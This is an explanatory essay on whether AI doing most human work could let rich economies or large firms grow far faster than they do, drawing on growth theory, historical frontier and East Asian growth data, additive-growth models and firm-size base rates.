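# Could advanced AI sustain faster growth than rich economies and large firms?

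## Growth rates and the causes of slow growth

Economic growth is the yearly percentage rise in what an economy produces, after adjusting for inflation. The usual measure of production is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. A firm's growth rate refers to its sales or assets.

Growth tends to slow as economies become richer and companies become larger. South Korea, Singapore and China all had spells of growth above 10 percent a year while they were still fairly poor, then slowed as they became richer (Clancy and Besiroglu, *The Great Inflection?*). Their rapid growth was catch-up growth, which comes from adopting machines and methods that other countries already have. A frontier economy already uses the best available technology, so it has to invent in order to grow. The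 standard example is the United States, where income per person has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) contrasts this record with much larger accelerations in the distant past. Among companies, a young one may double its sales in a year, but a very large one rarely does.

Some economists and AI researchers nevertheless expect that AI able to do most human work would let even the richest economies grow about ten times as fast as they do now. For that to happen, whatever slows rich economies today would have to be something peculiar to human workers, researchers or managers. If the cause lies elsewhere, in finite energy, say, or in the difficulty of running anything very large, then a machine society would slow down as well. (A machine society here means an economy in which AI agents do most of the work, research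 and management, whoever owns it.)

### Doubling times

Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a total that already includes the earlier increases. A growth rate is easiest to understand as the time output takes to double. If output grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. Marginal Revolution University's *The Rule of 70* approximates this by dividing 70 by the percentage rate. The approximation works well at low rates but becomes less accurate at high ones, giving 2.3 years at 30 percent growth when the correct figure is 2.6.

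| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Output after 10 years (start = 1) | Output after 50 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | 117 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

Davidson's plain-language companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the bottom row with a historical example. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between 1880 and 1950, which would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

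The literature uses two baselines for growth, which are easily confused. Total world output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, partly because the population has grown. Output per person in frontier economies has grown by about 2 percent a year. "Ten times faster" can therefore mean 30 percent or 20 percent a year, depending on the baseline.

### A higher level and a faster rate

Economists distinguish between a level effect, which makes a country richer once, and a growth effect, which is a lasting change in its growth rate. Saving is the standard example of a level effect. When a country saves and invests a larger share of its income, output grows quickly for some years while new factories go up. Growth then slows again as the economy settles at its new, higher level, as the economist Gregory Mankiw explains in his macroeconomics textbook.

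Many forecasts about AI describe a one-time increase in the level of output, though readers often take them to describe a lasting increase in its growth rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In one of his illustrative calculations, AI makes all software free. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so the gain would be limited and would occur only once. In another, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.75 percentage points to annual growth, which would then return to its earlier rate. A permanent rise in annual growth from 2 to 3 percent would add less at first, but it would overtake the 19 percent gain after about 18 years and double output relative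 to the old path after 71.

In year five, the statistics would not show which of these was under way. The distinction is also not sharp, because a long enough series of level effects, or one-off gains, adds up to a growth rate. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) raises the possibility that electricity, engines and semiconductors each only kept American growth from falling below 2 percent, and that AI will do the same. Sustained fast growth would then require a steady series of one-off gains that were larger or more frequent than those of the past 150 years.

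### The production function

Economists summarise how an economy turns inputs into output with an equation, the production function. Solow (1956) wrote it in general form as Y = F(K, L): output depends on capital and labour, and doubling both doubles output. The most common specific version is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), and L is labour, the amount of human work. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1 and typically one third, sets how much capital matters relative to labour. A is total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. Output equals productivity times capital times labour, with capital and labour each raised to a power below one.

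The damping produces diminishing returns. With a at one third and the workforce fixed, doubling all of a country's machines raises output by 26 percent. Doubling them again raises it by another 26 percent but costs twice as much. To double output through investment alone, the country would need eight times the capital. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. The first billion do a lot of good because they go to the workers who need them most. Once the world has ten billion, another billion adds very little because nobody is left to use them.

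The same equation works for growth rates. To a close approximation,

growth of Y = growth of A + a × growth of K + (1−a) × growth of L.

Investment comes out of output, so over long periods capital grows about as fast as output does. Putting that into the equation leaves

growth of Y = growth of L + (growth of A) / (1−a).

If the workforce grows by 0.5 percent a year and total factor productivity by 1 percent, the formula gives output growth of 2 percent a year, whatever the saving rate. For output to grow by 30 percent a year with the same workforce growth, total factor productivity would have to rise by nearly 20 percent a year. The World Bank, in *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), puts worldwide growth in total factor productivity at about 0.8 percent a year this decade, down from 1.4 percent in the 2000s.

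It therefore matters which inputs are accumulable, meaning that people can increase them by investing more. Capital is accumulable, but human labour largely is not. If machines could do the work of human labour (L), investment would increase both inputs together and the diminishing returns would disappear. Most of the case for very fast growth starts from that substitution.

Nobody observes total factor productivity (A) directly. Statisticians measure output, capital and labour, and A is the part of output that capital and labour don't explain. It includes technology, but also better management, the movement of workers to better firms, and every error in the other three figures. The World Bank attributes more than 40 percent of the recent slowdown in the world's potential growth to weaker total factor productivity, but harder research, obstructive regulation or badly run companies could each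 produce such a decline.

### How easily one input replaces another

In the Cobb–Douglas function, output can rise without limit if just one input does, however scarce the other remains. This property matters a great deal for AI. Whether real economies behave this way depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The elasticity is high for butter and margarine, close to zero for left and right shoes, and exactly one in the Cobb–Douglas function.

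When the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below one, the scarce input increasingly limits total output. Suppose a commute takes 30 minutes by train and 30 minutes on foot. A train twice as fast cuts the hour to 45 minutes, but even an infinitely fast train can't cut it below 30, because the walk still takes 30 minutes.

The commute is an exact case of the formula that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use for an economy made of many tasks:

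Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i, Σ means the sum over all tasks, and σ is the elasticity. With two tasks and σ at one half, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). Suppose a trip consists of a train leg and a walking leg, and a traveller could complete two train legs in an hour or two walking legs. Then Y₁ and Y₂ are both two, and Y is one full trip an hour. If Y₁ became infinite, Y would rise to two. Economists call the walk a weak link, or bottleneck task, because output cannot do without it and it improves slowly.

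Arguments about AI often confuse two elasticities of substitution, one between tasks and one between machines and people within a task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but a capable machine is a perfect substitute for a person within any single task. Someone who thinks AI will fully substitute for workers and someone who thinks the economy is full of bottlenecks can therefore both be right. They still have to settle how many tasks machines can take over and how soon machines will take over the last ones.

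### Three claims about AI and growth

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points (Shenk 2026, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*). The range is wide partly because people disagree and partly because they are defending different claims.

The mildest view is that AI raises growth somewhat. Estimates in a World Bank survey range from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point a year, and most of the American studies it covers assume a one-time boost spread over roughly a decade. For comparison, electrification may have added 0.9 points a year to European productivity growth once factories had reorganised around it. Economists as a group expect a similarly modest increase, even if AI becomes highly capable. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists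 considered a scenario for 2030 in which AI matches highly competent chief executives and robots outwork people in almost any home or factory. Their median forecast for US growth in that scenario was 3.5 percent a year, against 2.5 percent in their general forecast. The last decade in which US growth averaged more than 3.5 percent was 1992 to 2001.

A much stronger claim is that AI raises growth about tenfold. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, now the usual definition. In 2021 he gave it a probability of at least 10 percent by 2100. He got this by multiplying a chance of a little over 30 percent that human-level AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than one third that growth would explode if it did. The first estimate was a guess about AI timelines and is now out of date. The second bears on whether AI would overcome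 the usual limits on growth, and opinions on it differ widely. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, given AI that can do most or all human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, reach an estimate between these two positions. They infer expected growth from the largest American technology firms' spending on data centres, assuming the firms expect to earn the money back. Their estimate is long-run growth of about 7 percent a year, with enormous uncertainty. That rate would double output every decade, which would be extraordinarily fast for a frontier economy but is less than a quarter of the explosive threshold. Any error in the firms' expectations would also distort the estimate.

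The remaining claim is that growth, once high, stays high for decades. Clancy and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires it to last at least ten years, while Davidson's sets only a threshold for the annual rate. At 30 percent a year, output rises a hundredfold in under 18 years. If growth then fell back to 2 percent, the episode would have been a very large level effect. Fifty years at 30 percent would produce the half-millionfold increase shown in the table, and the supply of energy and materials would have to limit growth at some point before then.

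Growth can also start slowly and accelerate later. When Jones and Tonetti project past patterns of automation forward, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. When they let the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the second result mostly shows that the model leaves out some limit that the economy would reach first. But in both runs, growth accelerates late, as the last bottlenecks disappear. Growth in the first decade would therefore be weak evidence about growth in the fourth.

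### Growing together and pulling ahead

Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest is a separate question from how fast the whole economy could grow. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that when two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size doesn't change. US output is about eight times Britain's, and that ratio would hold even if both economies grew explosively, at 30 percent a year.

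A firm can also grow faster than the economy for a while by taking customers from its competitors or by buying them, but most of that growth cancels out in the national accounts. So a company that grows 30 percent a year for a decade does not prove that an economy could. A firm also cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. If one started at 1 percent of world output and grew by 30 percent a year while everything else grew by 3 percent, it would equal everything else combined in about 20 years. From then on, the firm would account for most of the world's growth, and anything that slowed the world economy would slow the firm too.

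### The proposed brakes

Economists and others have proposed at least seven reasons why growth slows. They do not all apply to the same thing.

- **Economies: a fixed labour force.** Capital runs into diminishing returns when the number of workers barely rises. A single firm can escape by hiring from its neighbours.
- **Mainly frontier economies: harder research.** Each further advance may take more effort than the one before. Catch-up economies and most firms can copy or buy what others discover, though a firm that lives off its own inventions cannot.
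- **Both: tasks that resist automation.** Slow steps hold back fast ones in a factory as they do in a nation, and organisations take years to rearrange themselves around a new tool.
- **Firms: coordination costs.** These are the losses to communication, supervision, delay and conflicting aims that come with size. Markets spare an economy much of this, but a machine society run as one organisation would face it in full.
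- **Economies: interest groups.** The economist Mancur Olson argued that stable societies accumulate distributional coalitions, groups organised to win a larger share of income rather than to increase the total. Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* offers the German tax code, whose complexity earns its advisers a living.
- **Both: loss of adaptability.** The economist Robin Hanson uses the word "rot" for the tendency of complex systems, such as old software, firms and legal codes, to become harder to change as they adapt and age.
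- **Economies, and in the end the world: physical limits.** Energy, land, materials and the time it takes to build factories all cap output. A single firm usually meets them as higher prices.

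## How fast rich economies grow

Output per person in the United States grew by about 2 percent a year between 1870 and 2014, from about $3,000 to more than $50,000 in 2009 prices. Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, uses the country as a stand-in for the frontier. Its growth was steady, averaging 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Output per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years of the Great Depression, but by 1939 it had passed its previous peak.

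Extrapolating 2 percent annual growth would have predicted American incomes well for over a century. Jones makes this point in a later paper but warns against relying on such extrapolation, because there are theoretical reasons why growth could slow down or speed up. The steady period is also short by historical standards, since growth before 1800 was a small fraction of 2 percent.

### The slowdown since the 1970s

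The long average conceals some large swings. Output per person grew by 2.50 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995. The change is sharper in output per hour worked, which Jones breaks down for American private business:

| Period | Growth of output per hour (% a year) | Part due to total factor productivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 1973–1990 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
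| 1990–1995 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 1995–2000 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 2007–2013 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The last column uses the growth of A divided by (1−a), as in the growth formula above, so productivity's contribution includes growth from the investment that productivity makes worthwhile. The rest comes from changes in the workforce's skills and in the ratio of capital to output.

After 1973 growth in output per hour halved, and the whole decline came from productivity. Economists still disagree about the cause. Growth nearly doubled in the late 1990s, as computers and the internet spread through American business. That is the most recent case of a new technology coinciding with much faster growth at the frontier, and it lasted about a decade. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) dates the return to below-average growth in output per hour to 2005.

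The newest growth forecast for rich countries as a group is close to the old average. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast 2026 growth of 2.1 percent for the advanced economies and 3.1 percent for the world, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook*. Both rates are for total output, so they include population growth.

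### What happens to fast growers

Poorer countries have grown much faster than this, but abnormally rapid growth rarely lasts. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared countries over medium and long periods and found that a country's current growth rate predicted its later one very poorly. This pattern is called regression to the mean. Temporary circumstances usually contribute to an extreme result, so the next result tends to be closer to the average.

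The paper was a response to forecasts that extrapolated China's and India's recent growth far into the future. Its 2013 conference version accepted that China might grow by 9 percent a year per person for another two decades, but argued that history made this a poor forecast. Twenty years of growth at 9 percent multiplies income per person by 5.6, compared with 1.5 at 2 percent. China has since slowed a great deal. The IMF's July 2026 forecasts, listed in Newsquawk's *IMF Lowers 2026 Global Growth Forecast*, put growth in total output for the year at 4.6 percent in China and 6.4 percent in India. So far, India's growth has held up better than the paper's argument would suggest.

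Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2011), in *When Fast Growing Economies Slow Down*, used international data starting in 1957 to look for an income level at which catch-up growth slows. They counted an economy as fast-growing if its output per person had risen by at least 3.5 percent a year over seven years. For comparison, Eichengreen (2011) put the average in advanced economies at about 1.5 percent. They defined a slowdown as a drop in the growth rate of at least 2 percentage points. Slowdowns tended to come when income per person reached around $17,000 in 2005 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. With more data, Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2013), in *Growth Slowdowns Redux*, found that slowdowns clustered at two income levels, $10,000–11,000 and $15,000–16,000.

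The evidence for an income threshold is weak, although one would fit the theory of catch-up growth, because a country that gets richer has fewer foreign methods left to copy. The sample contains only countries that were already growing unusually fast, and regression to the mean would make such a group slow down at any income. Moving from one threshold to two does not strengthen the evidence. *Traps on the Road to High Income*, a review of this literature, finds several studies in which middle-income countries are especially prone to slowdowns and several others with no such pattern. Pritchett and Summers consider regression to the mean the better-supported finding.

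Human-run economies have rarely sustained high growth for decades, even when they had decades of other countries' inventions to copy. This record provides a base rate for the claim that growth, once high, will stay high for decades, but it doesn't identify a cause of slowing growth that would or wouldn't affect machines.

### What East Asia's fast growth shows

South Korea, Singapore and China have all had periods of growth near 10 percent a year, a rate that doubles output about every seven years. Their firms built factories, power lines and housing fast enough to support that growth, and their banks, ministries and schools coped with the changes well enough for output to keep rising. So neither construction nor human institutions cap growth anywhere near 2 or 3 percent, and such a cap can't explain why rich countries grow at 2 percent.

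The growth equation gives a rough idea of how much new capital fast growth requires. Alwyn Young's growth accounting in the 1990s, which Jones cites, found that total factor productivity grew surprisingly slowly in the East Asian "miracle" economies, so most of their growth must have come from additional capital and labour. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity adds 2 percentage points a year and that labour input grows by 5 percent a year as more people take paid work. If a is one third, the capital stock must grow by 14 percent a year for output to grow by 10 percent. At that rate, the capital stock doubles in a little over five years.

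Explosive growth would require more than twice that. Capital such as factories, roads and power stations would have to grow by about 30 percent a year, doubling every 2.6 years, and no East Asian economy came close to that. These countries could also buy proven machines from foreign suppliers and sell much of their output abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. Their governments could also study how richer countries had handled the same industries. Governments in a frontier economy growing at 10 percent would have to write rules for products that nobody had regulated before, and East Asia offers little evidence on how fast institutions can do that.

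### Additive growth

The American slowdown looks puzzling partly because economists expect productivity to grow by a constant percentage. The standard exponential model multiplies total factor productivity, A, by (1 + g) every year. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, proposed that A instead rises by a fixed amount b each year, so its percentage growth rate, b/A, falls as A rises.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) work this out for the United States. (Callum Jones is a different economist from Charles Jones.) If American productivity is 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.025 each year, growth begins at 2.5 percent. After 40 years productivity has doubled, so the same increase is only 1.25 percent, and after 60 years it is 1 percent, in line with the data. Output per hour rises faster than productivity because higher productivity makes more investment worthwhile.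 With a at one third, output per hour is proportional to productivity to the power of 1.5, so the yearly gain in dollars keeps growing even as the growth rate falls.

The paper first fitted both models to the years 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast 1984 to 2019. The exponential model overshot badly, while the additive one stayed close to the actual figures. A more formal comparison used data back to 1890 and started by giving the exponential model a 90 percent probability. The data were inconclusive until 1960, but by the end of the sample nearly all the probability had shifted to the additive model. The additive model also forecast better in almost all of the 23 countries examined, with Ireland the notable exception. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan rose in roughly constant steps even during their "miracle" years. The later NBER version is a little more cautious. It claims strong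 evidence for additive growth in the United States and describes the international data as consistent with it.

The main objection concerns how strongly the evidence favours one model over the other. The LessWrong post *Report likelihood ratios*, a response to Philippon's original paper, found that the American data since 1954 were 50 times as probable under the additive model as under the exponential one. But yearly swings in productivity growth have become smaller since the 1950s, and the additive model captures this automatically because a swing of fixed size is a smaller percentage of a larger total. When both models allowed the swings to shrink, the ratio fell to 1.56 to 1, which would lead someone who began undecided to give the additive model a 61 percent probability. On British data going back to the 1200s, with breaks in the trend at Philippon's chosen dates, the exponential model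 fitted better by a factor of several thousand, although the post's author distrusted so large a number.

Callum Jones and colleagues partly answer this in their 2026 paper. They let the size of the swings change over time in both models, and the additive model still did better on American data. When they ignored volatility and compared only the central forecasts, the additive model's average squared error at ten years was less than half the exponential model's. But they concede that a model with some weaker acceleration in productivity could fit as well as a straight line. So American productivity growth has clearly fallen in percentage terms since the war, but the evidence that productivity rises in exactly constant steps is weaker.

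Even if growth is additive, AI could still accelerate it, because the size of the steps has changed before. Philippon places these breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and neither model can forecast one. In the United States, the step more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950. Explosive growth would need a much larger break. For productivity to grow by nearly 20 percent a year, the step would have to become about 20 times as large and then keep growing. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, no single model yet explains why growth has accelerated over the very long run but slowed over recent decades.

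### Vollrath's explanation of the American slowdown

The economist Dietrich Vollrath thinks that technology may have had little to do with it. Clancy, in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, sets out his preferred division of the fall in the growth of American output per person, which comes to 1.25 percentage points a year:

| Cause | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Slower growth of human capital | 0.80 |
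| Spending shifting from goods to services | 0.20 |
| Fewer workers and firms changing places | 0.15 |
| People moving between regions less | 0.10 |

Human capital here means how many people work and how skilled they are. The baby boomers were numerous and better educated than earlier generations, so growth rose as they entered the workforce and fell as they left it. An LSE blog article that makes this argument puts the turning point in the early 2000s, when the number of old people per worker began to rise. The 0.20 points for services come from their slow productivity growth. Vollrath argues in *Fully Grown* that most of these changes are signs of success, since people had fewer children and spent more on services because they had become rich.

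The four items add up to the whole slowdown, which leaves nothing for weaker technology to explain. This need not contradict Charles Jones's table, where the decline after 1973 came entirely from productivity, because the two describe different slowdowns. Jones's began in the 1970s and concerns output per hour, which an ageing population need not reduce. Vollrath's concerns the early twenty-first century and output per person, which falls when a smaller share of people work. Clancy also presents the breakdown as showing that technological progress could easily have kept its pace, not that it did.

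If Vollrath is right, nearly two thirds of the recent slowdown came from limits on human workers, who retire and can spend only so many years in school. Machines could ease those limits. But removing all four causes of the slowdown would only return American growth to its postwar rate. His breakdown explains why growth fell by about a percentage point, but it does little to explain why growth was never 10 or 30 percent.

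### Small and large rich economies

Large companies usually grow more slowly than small ones, but the American record suggests that the same isn't true of countries. Between 1870 and 2014, US output per person rose nearly 17-fold and the population grew about eightfold, so the whole economy became more than a hundred times larger. Output per person grew slightly faster after 1929 than before.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that size does not slow growth. In July 2026 the IMF forecast that the United States, the largest rich economy, would grow 2.3 percent that year, compared with 0.9 percent for the euro area and 0.6 percent for Japan, the smallest of the three. One year's forecasts are weak evidence, and part of the gap reflects population, which is shrinking in Japan. Callum Jones and colleagues also found that productivity growth has slowed gradually in New Zealand and Norway,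 much as it has in the United States.

Some small rich economies grow very fast for a while. The IMF expected Taiwan and South Korea to grow much faster than the advanced-economy average in 2026 because both supply the AI industry. The success or decline of a single industry can greatly change a small country's growth rate, so both the fastest and the slowest growth will tend to be in small countries.

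There is also a reason to expect an economy's size to have little effect on its growth rate. Two identical economies together grow at the same rate as each does alone. Removing the border between them would not require anyone to manage the combined economy, whereas merging two firms requires someone to manage the combined firm.

### AI's measured effect so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis completed in June, describes a steep rise in US investment in data centres and the chips inside them. The companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Demand for memory chips and other components has raised their prices enough to increase overall inflation.

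Consumers and firms are taking up AI quickly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all, and Carollo and colleagues judge that it has contributed little to national productivity growth so far. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. The researchers still expect large and lasting productivity gains eventually, and think AI is already speeding up some research and development.

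A new data centre counts as output in the year a company builds it, even if nobody ever makes good use of it. AI raises productivity only when the people and firms using it produce more with the same inputs. An investment boom can therefore raise growth for several years before AI improves much else. The IMF warned in October that AI investment could stop abruptly if investors came to expect lower profits.

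In forecasts published on December 4, 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, estimated that wider and more intensive use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth (Xinhua, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026). Fewer than 10 percent of people use it daily, and most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised their work around it.

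The OECD forecast that total US output would grow 2.5 percent in 2026, 2.4 percent in 2027 and 2.2 percent in 2028, as Feng Difan reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *OECD: Fed to Raise Rates This Month* (2026). It said that rising productivity had kept output growing even as hiring slowed, and that AI investment had supported demand. Even before subtracting population growth, the 2026 rate is only half a percentage point above the long-run average for output per person.

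## How fast large firms grow

An economy's size seems to have little effect on its growth rate. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's size has no effect on its growth rate either, and that its percentage growth in any year is random. A company with $10 million in sales would then have the same chance of growing by 20 percent next year as one with $10 billion. Each firm's size would be the product of many random yearly changes, producing a lognormal distribution of firm sizes in which most firms are small and a few are enormous, much as they are in reality.

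Large listed companies grow more slowly than small ones. But large firms tend to be older, and growth studies often leave out firms that closed or were sold. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from age or from these omissions.

### Growth by size

Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016), in *The Base Rate Book*, collected sales growth for the world's thousand most valuable listed companies from 1950 to 2015. They removed inflation and sorted the firms by their sales at the start of each period. Some of their size classes are:

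| Starting sales (2015 dollars) | Median growth over five years (% a year) | Standard deviation (points) | Share growing at least 20% a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 11.2 | 21.8 | 18% |
| $700 million–1.25 billion | 6.4 | 10.5 | 3.6% |
| $2–3 billion | 5.1 | 8.9 | 2.1% |
| $4.5–7 billion | 4.1 | 8.7 | 1.5% |
| $12–25 billion | 2.9 | 8.9 | 0.8% |
| Over $25 billion | 2.0 | 8.6 | 0.2% |
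| Over $50 billion | 1.5 | 8.3 | none of 1,099 |

Median growth falls with each step up in sales. Firms with more than $50 billion in sales typically grew more slowly than the American economy, which averaged 3.2 percent a year over the same period. The standard deviation, which measures how widely firms' growth rates spread around the average, hardly changes once sales pass about $2 billion. Growth still differs a good deal among very large firms, but almost none grow fast for a decade.

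The top row exaggerates the effect of size, because a company with sales under $325 million can be among the thousand most valuable in the world only if investors expect it to grow quickly. This bias matters less further down the table, where growth keeps falling as firms get larger.

Fast growth also tends not to last. The correlation between a firm's sales growth in one year and the next is 0.30, and between one five-year period and the next it is 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Firms regress to the mean much as countries do, and Mauboussin and colleagues advise forecasters looking three or more years ahead to give most of the weight to the median growth rate for firms of that size.

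Mauboussin and Callahan (2021), in *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates*, repeated the exercise for American companies from 1984 to 2020 without adjusting for inflation. Median annual growth over five years fell from 8.4 percent for firms with sales under $1 billion to 3.8 percent at $10–25 billion and 2.9 percent above $100 billion. Most of the decline had therefore occurred by the $10–25 billion range.

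Amazon is an exception to this record. In 2017 *The Economist* cited a forecast that Amazon, with sales of $136 billion, would grow by 16 percent a year until 2025. No company that large had grown so fast in the earlier data, but by 2021 Amazon was on course to grow by more than 27 percent a year over six years. Mauboussin and Callahan connect such cases to intangible assets such as software, which a firm can supply to another customer at little extra cost. Median five-year growth was 7.9 percent a year in technology and 5.0 percent in manufacturing. Growth also varied more in technology, because a better product can quickly make an intangible asset worthless. Sales at the phone maker BlackBerry, for example, shrank by almost 27 percent a year for a decade.

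A company with $30 billion in sales needs nearly $2 billion of new sales every year to grow by 6 percent, according to McKinsey Quarterly's *The do-or-die struggle for growth*. Its sample of 102 of the largest American companies had median sales growth of about 5 percent a year between 1994 and 2003, the same as the economy before adjusting for inflation. A large firm's growth also depends heavily on its market. Almost a third of the sample outgrew the economy and beat the stock market, and 90 percent of those were in finance, health care, high technology or retailing. Very few large firms grew fast in a slow market.

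### Growth by age

In *Firm Age and Performance* (2009), Loderer and Waelchli tried to separate the effects of a firm's age from those of its size. They followed 10,930 listed American companies between 1978 and 2004 and compared each firm's sales growth with the median for its industry in the same year, so that older firms would not appear slow just because their industry was declining. They also controlled for firm size, financial constraints, investment and specialisation.

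With those factors fixed, a newly listed firm's sales grew 7.1 percentage points faster than its industry's median. The lead shrank by about 0.8 points a year, and after eleven years the firm was growing more slowly than the median. Overhead, the cost of running the organisation rather than making its products, started out low relative to the firm's assets but passed the industry median after nine years.

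Companies often list their shares when business is going well, so regression to the mean would slow them down afterwards even if age had no effect. Loderer and Waelchli respond that profitability still declines with age when they leave out young firms or count age from the firm's legal founding. They attribute the decline to successful firms turning what worked into rules and routines that later make change difficult. Robin Hanson would count this as rot. Alternatively, young firms may grow fast because they started short of money and are catching up with the size they would otherwise have chosen. The regressions control for financial constraints only with a rough index.

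Age seems to slow growth even among firms of the same size. This result applies to listed companies relative to their industries, and it doesn't show whether an organisation staffed by machines would accumulate the same routines.

### Survival

Among more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009, a firm's chance of disappearing in a given year was roughly the same at every age, even if older firms grow more slowly and earn less (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015, *The mortality of companies*). About half of any group of firms disappeared within a decade, whatever their industry. If that rate held indefinitely, about one firm in a thousand would last a century, though there are weak signs in the data of a few more long-lived firms than this.

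"Death" here means a company stopped reporting its own sales. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45 percent of deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8 percent. Many "dead" firms therefore kept operating inside another company, and their sales became part of the buyer's growth.

Ageing could harm firms even if their death rate stays constant with age, because older firms are often larger and their size could offset the harm. Daepp and colleagues measured mortality by age without holding size fixed, so their result is compatible with Loderer and Waelchli's.

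Closures can also make small firms appear to grow faster than they do, compared with large ones. Suppose that half of a group of small firms grow by 20 percent a year, while the other half shrink by 20 percent and close. A study of the survivors would report 20 percent growth, although the group as a whole did not grow. A large firm that shrinks by 20 percent is more likely to stay in business, so its decline is more likely to be counted.

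Among the very largest firms, the bias can go in the opposite direction. McKinsey Quarterly found that large companies that grew more slowly than the economy over one business cycle were five times more likely to disappear in the next, usually because another company bought them. The ten-year figures in *The Base Rate Book* cover only firms that lasted the full ten years, so both biases could affect them. Neither seems large enough to explain why growth of 20 percent a year for a decade is fairly common among the smallest firms but unknown among the largest.

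### A growth curve for companies

Zhang, Kempes and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and a General Theory for the Growth of Public Companies*, tried to derive the slowdown from how companies finance their growth. They used the accounts of 31,553 listed American companies from 1950 to 2018 and measured a firm's size by its inflation-adjusted assets, A.

They began by comparing assets with net income, the profit left after all expenses. Across firms, net income I follows a power law:

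I = c A^0.85

Here c is a constant. Because the exponent is below one, income rises more slowly than assets. A firm with twice the assets earns about 1.8 times as much, and a firm with ten times the assets earns about 29 percent less per dollar of assets.

The next step was a budget. A firm can add to its assets by keeping its profits or by borrowing. American firms of all sizes owe roughly half the value of their assets, so each dollar of retained profit supports about two dollars of new assets. The yearly increase in assets is then about twice net income, and combining the constants into one, k, gives

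dA/dt = k A^0.85.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is k A^(−0.15), which falls as the firm gets larger. Solving the equation gives assets that grow as a power of time, t^(1/0.15), or about t^6.7. The exponent drops to about 5.8 once the calculation allows for small departures from the simple borrowing rule, and this matches the growth of actual companies:

A ≈ constant × t^5.8

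The percentage growth rate at time t is therefore 5.8/t:

| Effective age (years) | Growth rate of assets (% a year) | Assets (age 10 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 30 | 19 | 585 |
| 100 | 6 | about 630,000 |

(These are rates at a single moment. Over the whole year from age 10 to age 11, assets would rise by 74 percent, because the rate compounds.)

Zhang and colleagues worked out a firm's effective age from its assets when it first appeared in the data, not from its founding date, which the database does not record. A company that lists with large assets therefore starts with a high effective age. Because effective age is really a measure of size, the curve can't separate the effects of age and size, which Loderer and Waelchli tried to do.

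On this curve, a firm's growth rate falls slowly as the firm gets larger. It halves each time the firm's effective age doubles, by which point its assets have grown 56-fold. Sales growth falls faster with size in *The Base Rate Book*, where the median is about three quarters lower for firms with more than $50 billion in sales than for those with roughly $1 billion. Part of the difference may arise because sales also rise less than in proportion to assets.

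Among 3,160 Chinese companies, net income rose with assets to the power 0.83, close to the American figure. Liabilities differed from the American pattern, with larger Chinese firms borrowing more relative to their assets. The full equation still fitted the Chinese firms' growth well, but the simple power of time approximated it less closely than in the United States.

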